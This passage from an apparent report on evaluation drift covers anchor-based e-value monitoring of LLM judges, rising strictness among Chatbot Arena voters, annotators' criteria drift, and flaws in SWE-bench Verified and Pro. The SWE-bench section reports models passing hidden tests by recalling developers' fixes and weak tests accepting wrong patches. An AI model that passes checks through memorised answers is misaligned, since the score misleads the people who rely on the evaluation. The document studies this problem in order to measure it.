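The anchors show whether the judge has changed. If an airline releases a worse agent, its new conversations get lower scores, but an unchanged judge will keep giving the 200 saved answers the same scores on average. If the judge becomes stricter, both sets of scores fall.

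| What changed | Scores on new conversations | Scores on anchors |
|---|---|---|
| The product got worse | Fall | Stay the same |
| The judge got stricter | Fall | Fall |
| The judge got more lenient | Rise | Rise |
| The product got worse and the judge more lenient | Can go either way | Rise |

### Why a repeated 5% test raises false alarms

The obvious way to watch the anchors is to run a significance test after each new score. A 5% test gives a false alarm one time in 20 if someone runs it once. Every further test gives chance another opportunity. The risks don't simply add up, because successive tests share most of their data, but the total keeps rising. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a paper from 1978, gives the totals for tests at regular intervals on accumulating data:

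| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A false alarm is certain if there is no limit on the number of tests. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows this on a commercial dashboard for website experiments, which crossed its 95% threshold for declaring a winner even though the two pages being compared were identical.

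Li tried a common version of this method, which compares a moving window of recent anchor scores with the baseline. On streams where nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other. The moving window probably makes the problem worse, because it discards old evidence and a short run of unusual scores can dominate it. When Li changed the judge partway through, the alarm went off before the change in 16 of 60 streams.

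### Evidence as betting wealth

E-values solve this problem by treating a test as a series of bets. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a claim, such as "the judge has not changed". The odds are fair if the claim is true, so no strategy makes money on average. An e-value is the factor by which one bet multiplies the gambler's money. The gambler reinvests everything each time, so the gambler's wealth is the product of the e-values, and growth in that wealth is evidence against the claim.

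If the claim is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches N times its starting value to 1/N, however long the betting continues. Suppose the gambler starts with one unit and plans to quit on reaching 20. In a fair game, the gambler leaves with at most one unit on average. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20 units, the average would exceed one. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as Markov's inequality, which gives the limit for a single moment, extended to all moments at once. A team can therefore check the wealth after every anchor without raising the error rate.

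For an anchor with human grade h and current judge score y, Li defines a rescaled gap:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

It equals 0.5 when the judge and the human grade agree and is higher when the judge is more generous. The baseline q is the average gap for the original judge over all the anchors. A bet that the judge has become more lenient has the e-value

e = 1 + λ(g − q)

and a bet that it has become stricter has the e-value

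e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet. The monitor must set λ before the new score arrives, so it estimates a good value from earlier gaps. It also caps λ so that the wealth can't become negative. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and each e-value averages 1, which makes the bet fair.

With R rubrics and two directions, the monitor has 2R separate bets that could each succeed by luck. It therefore raises the threshold from 1/α to 2R/α, where α is the error rate. Five rubrics and a 5% error rate give a threshold of 10/0.05 = 200.

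Suppose the baseline is 0.50, the judge becomes more lenient on one rubric, and every later anchor has a gap of exactly 0.60. With λ fixed at 1, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.1:

| Anchors after the change | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 17 |
| 55 | 189 |
| 56 | 208 |

The alarm comes after 56 anchors. At one anchor for every five conversations, that is 280 conversations.

Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, which makes the wealth grow more slowly. If the gaps alternated between 0.80 and 0.40, the average would still be 0.60, but the wealth would be multiplied by 1.3 and then by 0.9. Each pair of anchors would raise it by 17% instead of 21%, and the alarm would go off after 67 anchors.

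Real changes can also be much smaller. A move of 0.10 in the rescaled gap means the judge's scores rose by 0.20, or almost a whole grade on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest average rise in Li's test of a real version change was 0.072, which moves the gap by only 0.036. Even if the gap didn't vary, a bet of 1 would need 131 anchors to detect this rise at Li's lower threshold of 100. A larger bet would detect it sooner, but the monitor has to estimate the right size from noisy gaps.

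### Three verdicts and a guard window

The main monitor and the anchors have separate alarms, and Li combines them into one of three verdicts:

- "none" if neither alarm goes off;
- "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, within a set number of conversations after it, or without it;
- "system", meaning the product, if the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that number.

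The set number is called the guard window. The monitor needs it because a stricter judge also lowers the scores on new conversations, so the main alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. Suppose the judge has become stricter, the window is 50 conversations, and the main alarm goes off at conversation 700. If the anchor alarm follows at 730, the verdict is "judge". If it follows at 800, the verdict is "system", and the team may roll back a product that has nothing wrong with it.

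The anchors must therefore provide evidence quickly enough. Li tested this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25, with some added noise. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five conversations, the anchor alarm typically came 120 conversations after the change, and the verdict was "judge" in all 60 streams. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 conversations, the alarm typically came after 420 conversations, and the verdict was "system" in 48 of the 60 streams, even though the product hadn't changed.

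Having the strong judge score more of the new conversations helps the main monitor find real product faults, but it also makes the monitor react sooner to a stricter judge. A team that raises the sampling rate may therefore also need to re-score anchors more often.

A wider guard window is the easiest remedy. Its main drawback is that the team has to wait for the window to pass before blaming the product. At 1,000 conversations a day, a window of 300 takes about seven hours. The wait doesn't weaken the limit on false anchor alarms, because Ville's inequality holds over any length of time.

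If only the product changes, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most the anchor alarm's error rate. Li claims in the conclusion that a similar limit applies to the opposite error, blaming the product when the judge has changed, but the proofs don't establish one. The 48 wrong verdicts show how often that error can happen when the anchors are too few and too slow.

### Tests with two real judge changes

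Li used two datasets with human grades. In the first, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each chatbot answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The second, TL;DR, contains summaries of Reddit posts graded on four rubrics. Li took 1,498 items from each dataset and simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change at item 300. Each alarm had an error rate of 10%.

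The first test replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li calls this a silent version change, although it also meant moving to a smaller model. The new judge was slightly more lenient on most rubrics, and the number of anchors largely determined whether the monitor noticed:

| Anchors | One re-scored every | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
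| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With 200 anchors, the median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The 60 detections on HelpSteer2 probably include two false alarms from before the change, because Li reports a 97% detection rate when comparing the monitor with other methods. The monitor also raised two false alarms in 60 streams with no change, which is within the 10% limit.

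None of these streams led to a "system" verdict, but this was an easy test of attribution because the main monitor reacts only when scores fall, and a more lenient judge raises them.

In a harder test, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but told it to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the main alarm in some streams. In half of the 120 streams for each dataset, Li also made the product worse. The table shows how many streams ended with the verdict "judge", which Li counts as correct whether or not the product also got worse.

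| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

All the other verdicts were "system". Results were better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, so the anchors triggered the alarm after a median of 205 items, compared with 370 on HelpSteer2.

Li also tried Page–Hinkley, an older method that adds up deviations from a baseline, after setting its threshold using 60 streams without a change. Its false alarm rate was acceptable, at 8% on HelpSteer2, but it detected the version change in only 8% of streams. The older methods therefore had another weakness besides repeated testing, because calibrating this one to control false alarms left it almost unable to detect a small change.

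The monitor costs somewhat less than having the strong judge score everything. A call to the cheap judge costs an eighth as much as a call to the strong one. With the 30% sample and one anchor for every five items, the expected cost is 12.5% + 30% + 20% = 62.5% of the full price, and Li measured about 64%. The 300-item window that produced 110 correct verdicts raised this to between 68% and 71%. At Li's prices, a million conversations would cost about $1,560 with the strong judge alone and about $1,100 with this monitor, plus the cost of human grading for the anchors. A configuration that cost 21% of the full price missed most of the product faults.

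### What the tests leave open

All 60 streams simulate the same judge change. Li scored the items once with each judge and then drew many simulated streams from the stored scores. The result of 60 out of 60 shows that the monitor can reliably detect this change, but it doesn't measure what share of future updates the monitor would catch.

The product changes were partly artificial too. For the main HelpSteer2 test, Li made creative writing less helpful by drawing later answers from a small pool that the strong judge had rated low and the cheap judge had rated high. The fault was deliberately hard to find because the cheap judge scored these answers well. The monitor correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 streams, and wrongly returned "none" in 17 and "judge" in two. On TL;DR, it was correct in 56 of 60. Across different topics and rubrics in HelpSteer2, detection ranged from 0% to 100%,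 and it was close to zero for most faults in complexity or verbosity. A real fault might be easier to find because it affects many topics, or it might be too slight to detect.

In the simulations, an unchanged judge also returned the same stored score every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four hosted judges at temperature 0, repeating the same judgments ten times. Two repeats gave different verdicts between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the judge and benchmark. This noise is harmless if the baseline is the judge's true average. But a baseline from one pass over the anchors will be slightly wrong, and over a long enough period the monitor can treat that error as a change in the judge. This is another reason to score the anchors more than once at the start.

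#### Simultaneous changes

When both alarms go off within the guard window, the rule always returns "judge". In the stricter-prompt test with a 300-item window, 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 came from streams in which the product had also become worse. Those verdicts correctly identified the change in the judge but didn't flag the worse product. Li reasons that nobody can trust the main alarm once its reference has changed.

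A team could then use the new judge to score saved conversations from before and after the alarm. If the later ones score lower on similar requests, the product probably got worse as well. The team should do this even when only the anchor alarm went off, because a more lenient judge can hide a decline in the product.

#### Anchors unlike current traffic

The anchors can reveal a change only on the kinds of answers they contain. Wang and colleagues removed prompts in languages other than English from HelpSteer2, so anchors from that dataset would not show that a judge had become stricter with German answers. A change in how the judge scores one topic can also go unnoticed, because Li pools the anchors from all topics. If the judge lowers its scores by 0.20 on a sixth of the anchors, the average falls by only 0.03.

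An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the traffic changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PromptOps* with German and English shopping conversations. They tuned a judge's scoring guide on earlier human grades, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. In one setup, the judge's typical error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points on a five-point scale, and it went from much more accurate than the original, untuned prompt to slightly less accurate. Neither the model nor its prompt changed when the mix did, so rescoring frozen anchors would not have detected the problem. If the judge's errors made the new conversations look worse, Li's rule could have led to the wrong conclusion that the product had got worse.

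Fresh human grades can catch this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has at least three people grade about 300 new items each week, with extra weight on recent additions to the catalog. The team compares the judge's agreement with these people to their agreement with one another, so a week of unusually difficult items doesn't count against the judge. This takes far more human time than frozen anchors, but it tests the judge on the product's current output.

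#### Errors in the human grades

Mistakes in the anchor grades don't create a change in the gaps where there was none. If people gave an answer 0.50 when it deserved 0.75, the gap is too high by the same amount before and after a judge change, so the error cancels out of the average shift. Poor grades do add variation to the gaps and can delay the alarm, and some rubrics have much less reliable grades than others. In HelpSteer2, the kappa between graders was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity.

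A team that only wants to know whether the judge has changed could replace the human grade in the formula with the original judge's score for the same anchor. This would probably be faster, since two versions of a judge tend to agree with each other more than with people. But the human grades help with the next decision, because they show whether the new judge moved closer to people's opinions or further away.

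The formula can miss changes that cancel out in the average. When Li switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average correctness score moved by only 0.008, but about 30% of the answers got a different grade. An alarm based on correctness alone could easily have missed this. A team that uses the scores to choose between individual answers therefore still needs Zhang and Yang's check for a changed order.

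The frozen grades become outdated if the company changes its idea of a good answer. It then needs new anchors or new grades, and a new baseline. If the new graders are also stricter than the old ones, the gap will change even though the judge hasn't. Having both groups grade some of the same answers would show how much of the change comes from the graders.

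## Chatbot Arena voters who became harder to satisfy

Li's monitor compares a judge with human grades, but the people who grade can change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured such a change on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two models. The visitor then votes that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't go by reputation.

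The study covers 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Each vote compares two models that are either dated snapshots or have published weights, so they should not have changed. The study excludes model names whose underlying model can change.

A plain monthly average of the share of "both are bad" votes would be misleading because the mix of model pairs kept changing. Models were added and removed, and according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's original paper, the site deliberately collects more votes on pairs of similar strength. So Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time. Within the same pair, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and it averaged 17.1% over the period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to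 23.3%.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. The estimated share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, but few pairs lasted that long. Most votes (92%) came in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that people had judged for only about two months, so the estimate combines many short periods. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the share rose 1.10 points a month.

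A model drawn from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so anyone tracking only that share would have missed the improvement.

### Why verdicts can drift while rankings hold

Chen and colleagues explain this with an acceptance threshold. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter accepts. The voter rejects both answers when

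max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10. With a threshold of 5, model A wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the same answers get "both are bad".

Voters need a remembered standard to decide whether an answer is good enough, and that standard can rise when they use better models elsewhere. They don't need one to choose the better of two answers in front of them.

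The formula alone doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, though. Suppose that in 100 comparisons A wins 60, B wins 30 and voters reject both answers in 10, so A has two thirds of the decisive votes. Voters then raise their threshold and reject both answers in 18 of the comparisons that previously had a winner. If A had won 12 of those and B six, A still has two thirds (48 of 72). If A had won all 18, its share falls to 58%, and if B had won all 18, A's share rises to 83%.

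On Arena, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The estimated change was 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval over the 7.4 months was at most 1.9 points in either direction. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in that time. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and then partly recovered.

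The gap between two models' ratings can change even when their shares of the decisive votes don't. Some rating methods, including the one in this study, count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. In the example where A keeps two thirds of the decisive votes, its score falls from 65% to 62%, and its lead shrinks from about 108 rating points to 85. A still ranks higher, but the order can be fragile for other reasons. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes can change which model ranks first.

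### Five rival explanations

Voters could have judged the same models more harshly for reasons other than stricter standards. The table shows how much "both are bad" verdicts still rose when the study controlled for four of these reasons.

| Explanation | Test | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Different voters | Same voter at different dates | 1.90 |
| | Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
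| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, code, math and difficulty | 1.63 |
| | Only easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Changed models | Only OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| | Only models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Changed interface | Only trends between major page changes | 2.61 |
| | Only trends between any page changes | 1.03 |

The rise persisted when the study compared each voter with themselves, so a changing crowd can't be the only cause. Newcomers were also stricter. For each month later that someone first voted, their first verdict on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

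The test for changed models is needed because a model can get worse without new weights, as the faults in Anthropic's servers showed. Checking answer length would probably reveal a new length limit or system prompt, but not a fault that made answers worse without making them shorter.

The interface tests use the public code of the voting page, which changed 56 times. At the 11 major changes, the share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, no more than on dates without a major change. The two interface estimates in the table still differ by a factor of 2.5, which is another reason not to treat 1.71 as precise.

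The fifth explanation is that people reject an ordinary answer because they have just seen an excellent one. Arena chooses which models each voter sees, so the data come close to a natural experiment. A stronger model in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher. If better AI raised people's standards, it probably did so slowly, but the study can't confirm that better AI was the cause. It doesn't record what AI people used elsewhere, and the average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over time, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data equally well. The data also can't show whether voters raised their threshold or became better at spotting flaws.

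### What the voting log leaves uncertain

Each voter appears in the log as a scrambled code based on their network address. Hundreds of people at a university can share one address, and one person can vote from home, work and a phone. Some "same voter" comparisons may therefore involve different people, and some apparent newcomers may be regulars on a new connection. Only 6% of the codes appear over a month or more, though they account for 29% of the votes.

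More seriously, the log lacks the text of the prompts. It has seven difficulty tags for each one, which a language model assigned afterward. Suppose voters learn that models often miscount the letters in a word and start asking such questions. The language model may tag these prompts as easy, and voters will reject more answers without having become stricter. Comparing each voter's earlier and later votes wouldn't help, because each voter may have learned to ask these questions in between.

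Chen and colleagues estimate that unrecorded features of prompts could account for the whole rise only if recorded and unrecorded features together explained 23% of the variation in votes. The recorded features explain 2%. The estimate assumes that the unrecorded features are as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could explain part of it. Votes on repeated prompts would provide a better test, but the log has too few of them for a precise estimate.

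### Subtracting the drift that models share

Seventeen of the 18 frozen models with enough votes appeared to get significantly worse. To correct for voters becoming harder to satisfy, Chen and colleagues estimated how much the share of "both are bad" votes changed each month on pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracted those changes from that model's own results. The average rise in the share fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and only three models still had a significant rise.

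A small invented example shows the arithmetic:

| Pair | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pair 1 | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| Reference pair 2 | 20% | 26% | +6 |
| Model X against model Y | 15% | 22% | +7 |

The reference pairs show a shared rise of six points. Subtracting it from X's June figure gives 16%, which reduces X's apparent decline from seven points to one. The correction can also reveal that an assistant improved. If a company updates its assistant and the rejection rate against a frozen opponent stays at 15%, the corrected June figure is 9%, so the update made the assistant better.

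Subtracting the same number of points from every pair is reasonable because the rise was similar for weak, middling and strong pairs (1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points a month). But the method removes anything that affects all the pairs, including harder prompts or a new page layout. This is useful for comparing models, but it means the method's success isn't evidence that voters became stricter. Users also keep giving the frozen models new prompts, so a set of saved prompts and answers would be a better-controlled reference.

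### Scientists and annotators who graded twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a saved item of this kind in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea, and the researchers didn't know it would return. Between rounds, the team tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match the first ratings.

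The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10, but the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, so after correction the AI ideas were 0.16 points worse. Without the repeated idea, the change would have looked like an improvement. The researchers had, if anything, become more lenient, whereas Arena's voters had become harder to satisfy.

The correction is noisy because each researcher rated only one repeated idea. The rise in the repeated idea's rating was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to +0.45. That interval includes the original gain of 0.29, so the experiment can't show whether the tuning helped. Researchers didn't significantly change the relative weights they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, which suggests that any shift was in how generously they rated overall.

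Standards can also jump between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators marked which examples annoyed them. One annotator marked 5.6% of examples as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. Of 80 hidden repeats, this annotator gave 67 the same label and changed only two to "annoying", too few to establish a drift. Because the items were in random order, the jump affected all groups of papers alike and distorted the overall rate more than comparisons between groups.

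### Criteria that change during grading

Arena's voters may have applied a higher standard to the same question, but people can also change what they look for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine developers use a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks and compares the checks with the user's own grades. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets.

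Some developers added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two started with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, but after seeing more results they decided it was enough if most were. If 70 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 20 contain mostly proper nouns, this change raises the pass rate from 70% to 90%. One developer kept giving bad grades to outputs that now seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

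Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before grading, because people need to see outputs to find out what they want. They also doubt that more time would have solved this, since a new model can make new kinds of mistakes.

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), tested this with 20 people. Dietitians, math teachers and ordinary users wrote criteria from a prompt alone, then revised them after reading three answers. All the groups kept adding criteria. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterward, they wrote an average of 4.2 each.

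Some additions corrected an omission, as when one dietitian ruled out paleo diets after an answer recommended one. Others only described something the grader had liked, such as a bulleted list of foods. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether these people had learned what they wanted or had overfitted their criteria to three particular answers. They suggest that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and review those criteria afterward. They didn't test whether the revised criteria gave more reliable scores, so their study shows that criteria change but not that they improve.

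### When to grade old runs again

Whether a changed standard is an error depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know whether its model got worse should subtract the effect of stricter voters. If it wants to know whether customers are satisfied today, it should keep that effect, because customers' higher expectations affect how satisfied they are. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. They make a similar point about training data, where an "acceptable" label from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than one from 2024.

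A newly discovered requirement is different. Suppose the airline's graders notice in June that its agent sometimes promises refunds the airline doesn't give. Those promises were just as harmful in March, even though nobody had written a rule against them, so the team should add the rule and grade the March transcripts again. It should also mix the March and June transcripts in random order and hide the dates, so that if the graders become stricter while grading, both months are affected equally.

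Relaxed criteria deserve more suspicion. Accepting "mostly proper nouns" may be sensible if a person will read the list, but if the list feeds a database that accepts only names, the developer has lowered the standard to fit the model. A rough test of a new standard is whether the grader can write it as a rule, justify it without relying on what the model produced, and get the same verdicts from a colleague who uses it. A change that came only from the grader's mood would fail this test.

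Any automatic judge must then also follow the new rule. Kleinkop and colleagues count a policy change as one cause of judge drift, because an unchanged judge will keep enforcing the old policy. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, writing experts revise the grading guidelines when the same problem keeps appearing, and the team then retunes the judges to match. A person reviews any new rubric that retuning produces before the judge uses it, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back.

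## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: finding that a score has lost its meaning

A score can lose its meaning even if nobody changes the tasks, the tests or the grading standard. SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task coding benchmark whose scores vary by several points from run to run, is a well-documented case. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July.

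### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that came with its own tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the change, but not those tests. The harness applies the agent's patch (its edits to the code) and runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the developers' fix must now pass, and tests that passed both before and after it must still pass. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved.

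This makes tasks easy to produce, but the developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, so other correct fixes can fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn. The issue is that a function ignores its `copy` setting. To pass, an agent must make the function emit a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees.

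To remove such tasks, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task, and a severe rating from any one of them excluded it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the review excluded 68.3% overall. Verified contains 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase wasn't only due to removing harder tasks.

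### The audit of 138 tasks

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

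The 59.4% refers to 82 of the 138 audited tasks, which is 16% of the full suite of 500. Nobody audited the other 362. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room for a genuine improvement to raise the score.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated a lower error rate of 5 to 10% for the whole suite. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions could solve and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI later reviewed more tasks with more people, including some tasks that o3 solved occasionally, which Brand and Denain's sample may have missed.

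Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests. One of these was based on an issue requesting that pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports but the issue never mentions. If an agent reads type hints correctly through a function with any other name, the import fails before the tests check any diagrams.

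Another 18.8% tested behavior that nobody had requested. For example, a task from the mathematics library sympy says only that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. The developers' pull request fixed that fault and two others, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

### What a recited fix proves

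GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The test for one of them, a Django task, unfairly requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's visible reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, so it passed the test by using prior knowledge of the developers' change.

OpenAI then looked for such knowledge systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit the details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judge rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. People read the strongest cases, and OpenAI published one for each model.

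These examples aren't equally convincing. Gemini received only a task identifier, yet it produced the corrected text pattern and the exact line numbers of the change, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the fix. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, but that comment was in the public code until the fix deleted it. Claude had clearly memorized part of the project, but it may not have seen the fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix exactly, including a check on the password that the hint didn't mention, but a good programmer might have guessed it.

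A model that recites a task's solution has been exposed to it, but might have solved the task anyway. A task can also be contaminated even if the model fails to recite its solution, since remembering one parameter name can be enough to pass. OpenAI didn't report what share of tasks each model could recite, so we can't tell from the probe how many points memory added.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026) points out that scores start near 0%, which shows that models don't simply memorize the answers. This is a good reply to the view that scores come entirely from memorization, but a weaker one to OpenAI's claim about later models, which had more chances to see the fixes and were competing over the last few points.

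### The successor and its retraction

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid both problems. To reduce contamination, they bought private code from startups and took public code only from projects with copyleft licenses, which they expected to discourage companies from training on it. To avoid cases like `get_annotation`, they added a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of functions the tests would call. The tasks were also larger, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public.

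The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a critic posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark. It reports many tests that barely check the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. Another task has a test that passes only if the code returns "false" when checking whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct answer is "true", but the project had a bug when the benchmark copied its tests.

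OpenAI did its own audit after the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews then covered those tasks:

- Investigator agents explored each project, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts several times over, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
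- Five engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro at about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026. The defects included overly strict tests, missing requirements, weak tests and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two.

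Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter selected, so they could have missed flaws in the other 445. OpenAI reports no false alarm rate for either review. The engineers' most common finding was weak tests, in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%, so even the type of flaw was partly a matter of judgment.

A model can still pass some of the tasks labeled "broken." A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 482 remain after removing the 249 that the engineers flagged. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

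### Errors that cancel and then stop canceling

Let c be the share of tasks that a model can solve correctly by its own work. The tests wrongly reject a fraction r of those solutions. On the remaining tasks, the model passes a fraction w anyway, because the test is weak or because it remembers or copies the answer. Its score is

S = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)w

Some invented values show what this does to a trend.

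| | c | r | w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| More skilled model | 80% | 20% | 20% | 68% |
| Same skill as the first, but remembers what the hidden tests want | 50% | 5% | 20% | 57.5% |

The first score matches the model's true skill only by luck. When skill rises by 30 points, the score rises by only 18, because each point of real improvement adds 1 − r − w points to the score. As models improve, they produce more correct solutions for strict tests to reject and fewer wrong ones for weak tests to accept, so a suite that once overstated skill can start to understate it. In the last row, the score rises by 7.5 points with no improvement in skill.

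Real errors on Verified also offset each other. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimate that loosening overly strict tests would add a median of 45 tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. They also cite SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of leading submissions' previously passing patches. Their figures imply that an average top-30 submission solves about 373 tasks. Subtracting 20% and adding 45 leaves 343, so the score would fall only six points, from 75% to 69%, even though about 120 verdicts would change. Both corrections are rough, because some of the 45 would be wrong patches that looser tests let through, and some of SWE-ABS's new tests may be too strict.

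### Ways to find the faults, and their false alarms

| Method | What it can reveal | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Review tasks that strong models keep failing | Strict tests, missing requirements | The task is simply hard |
| Review patches that passed | Weak tests | The reviewer dislikes the style, or a new test is too strict |
| Ask the model to recite solutions | Exposure during training | The fix is easy to guess, or the questioner leaks it |
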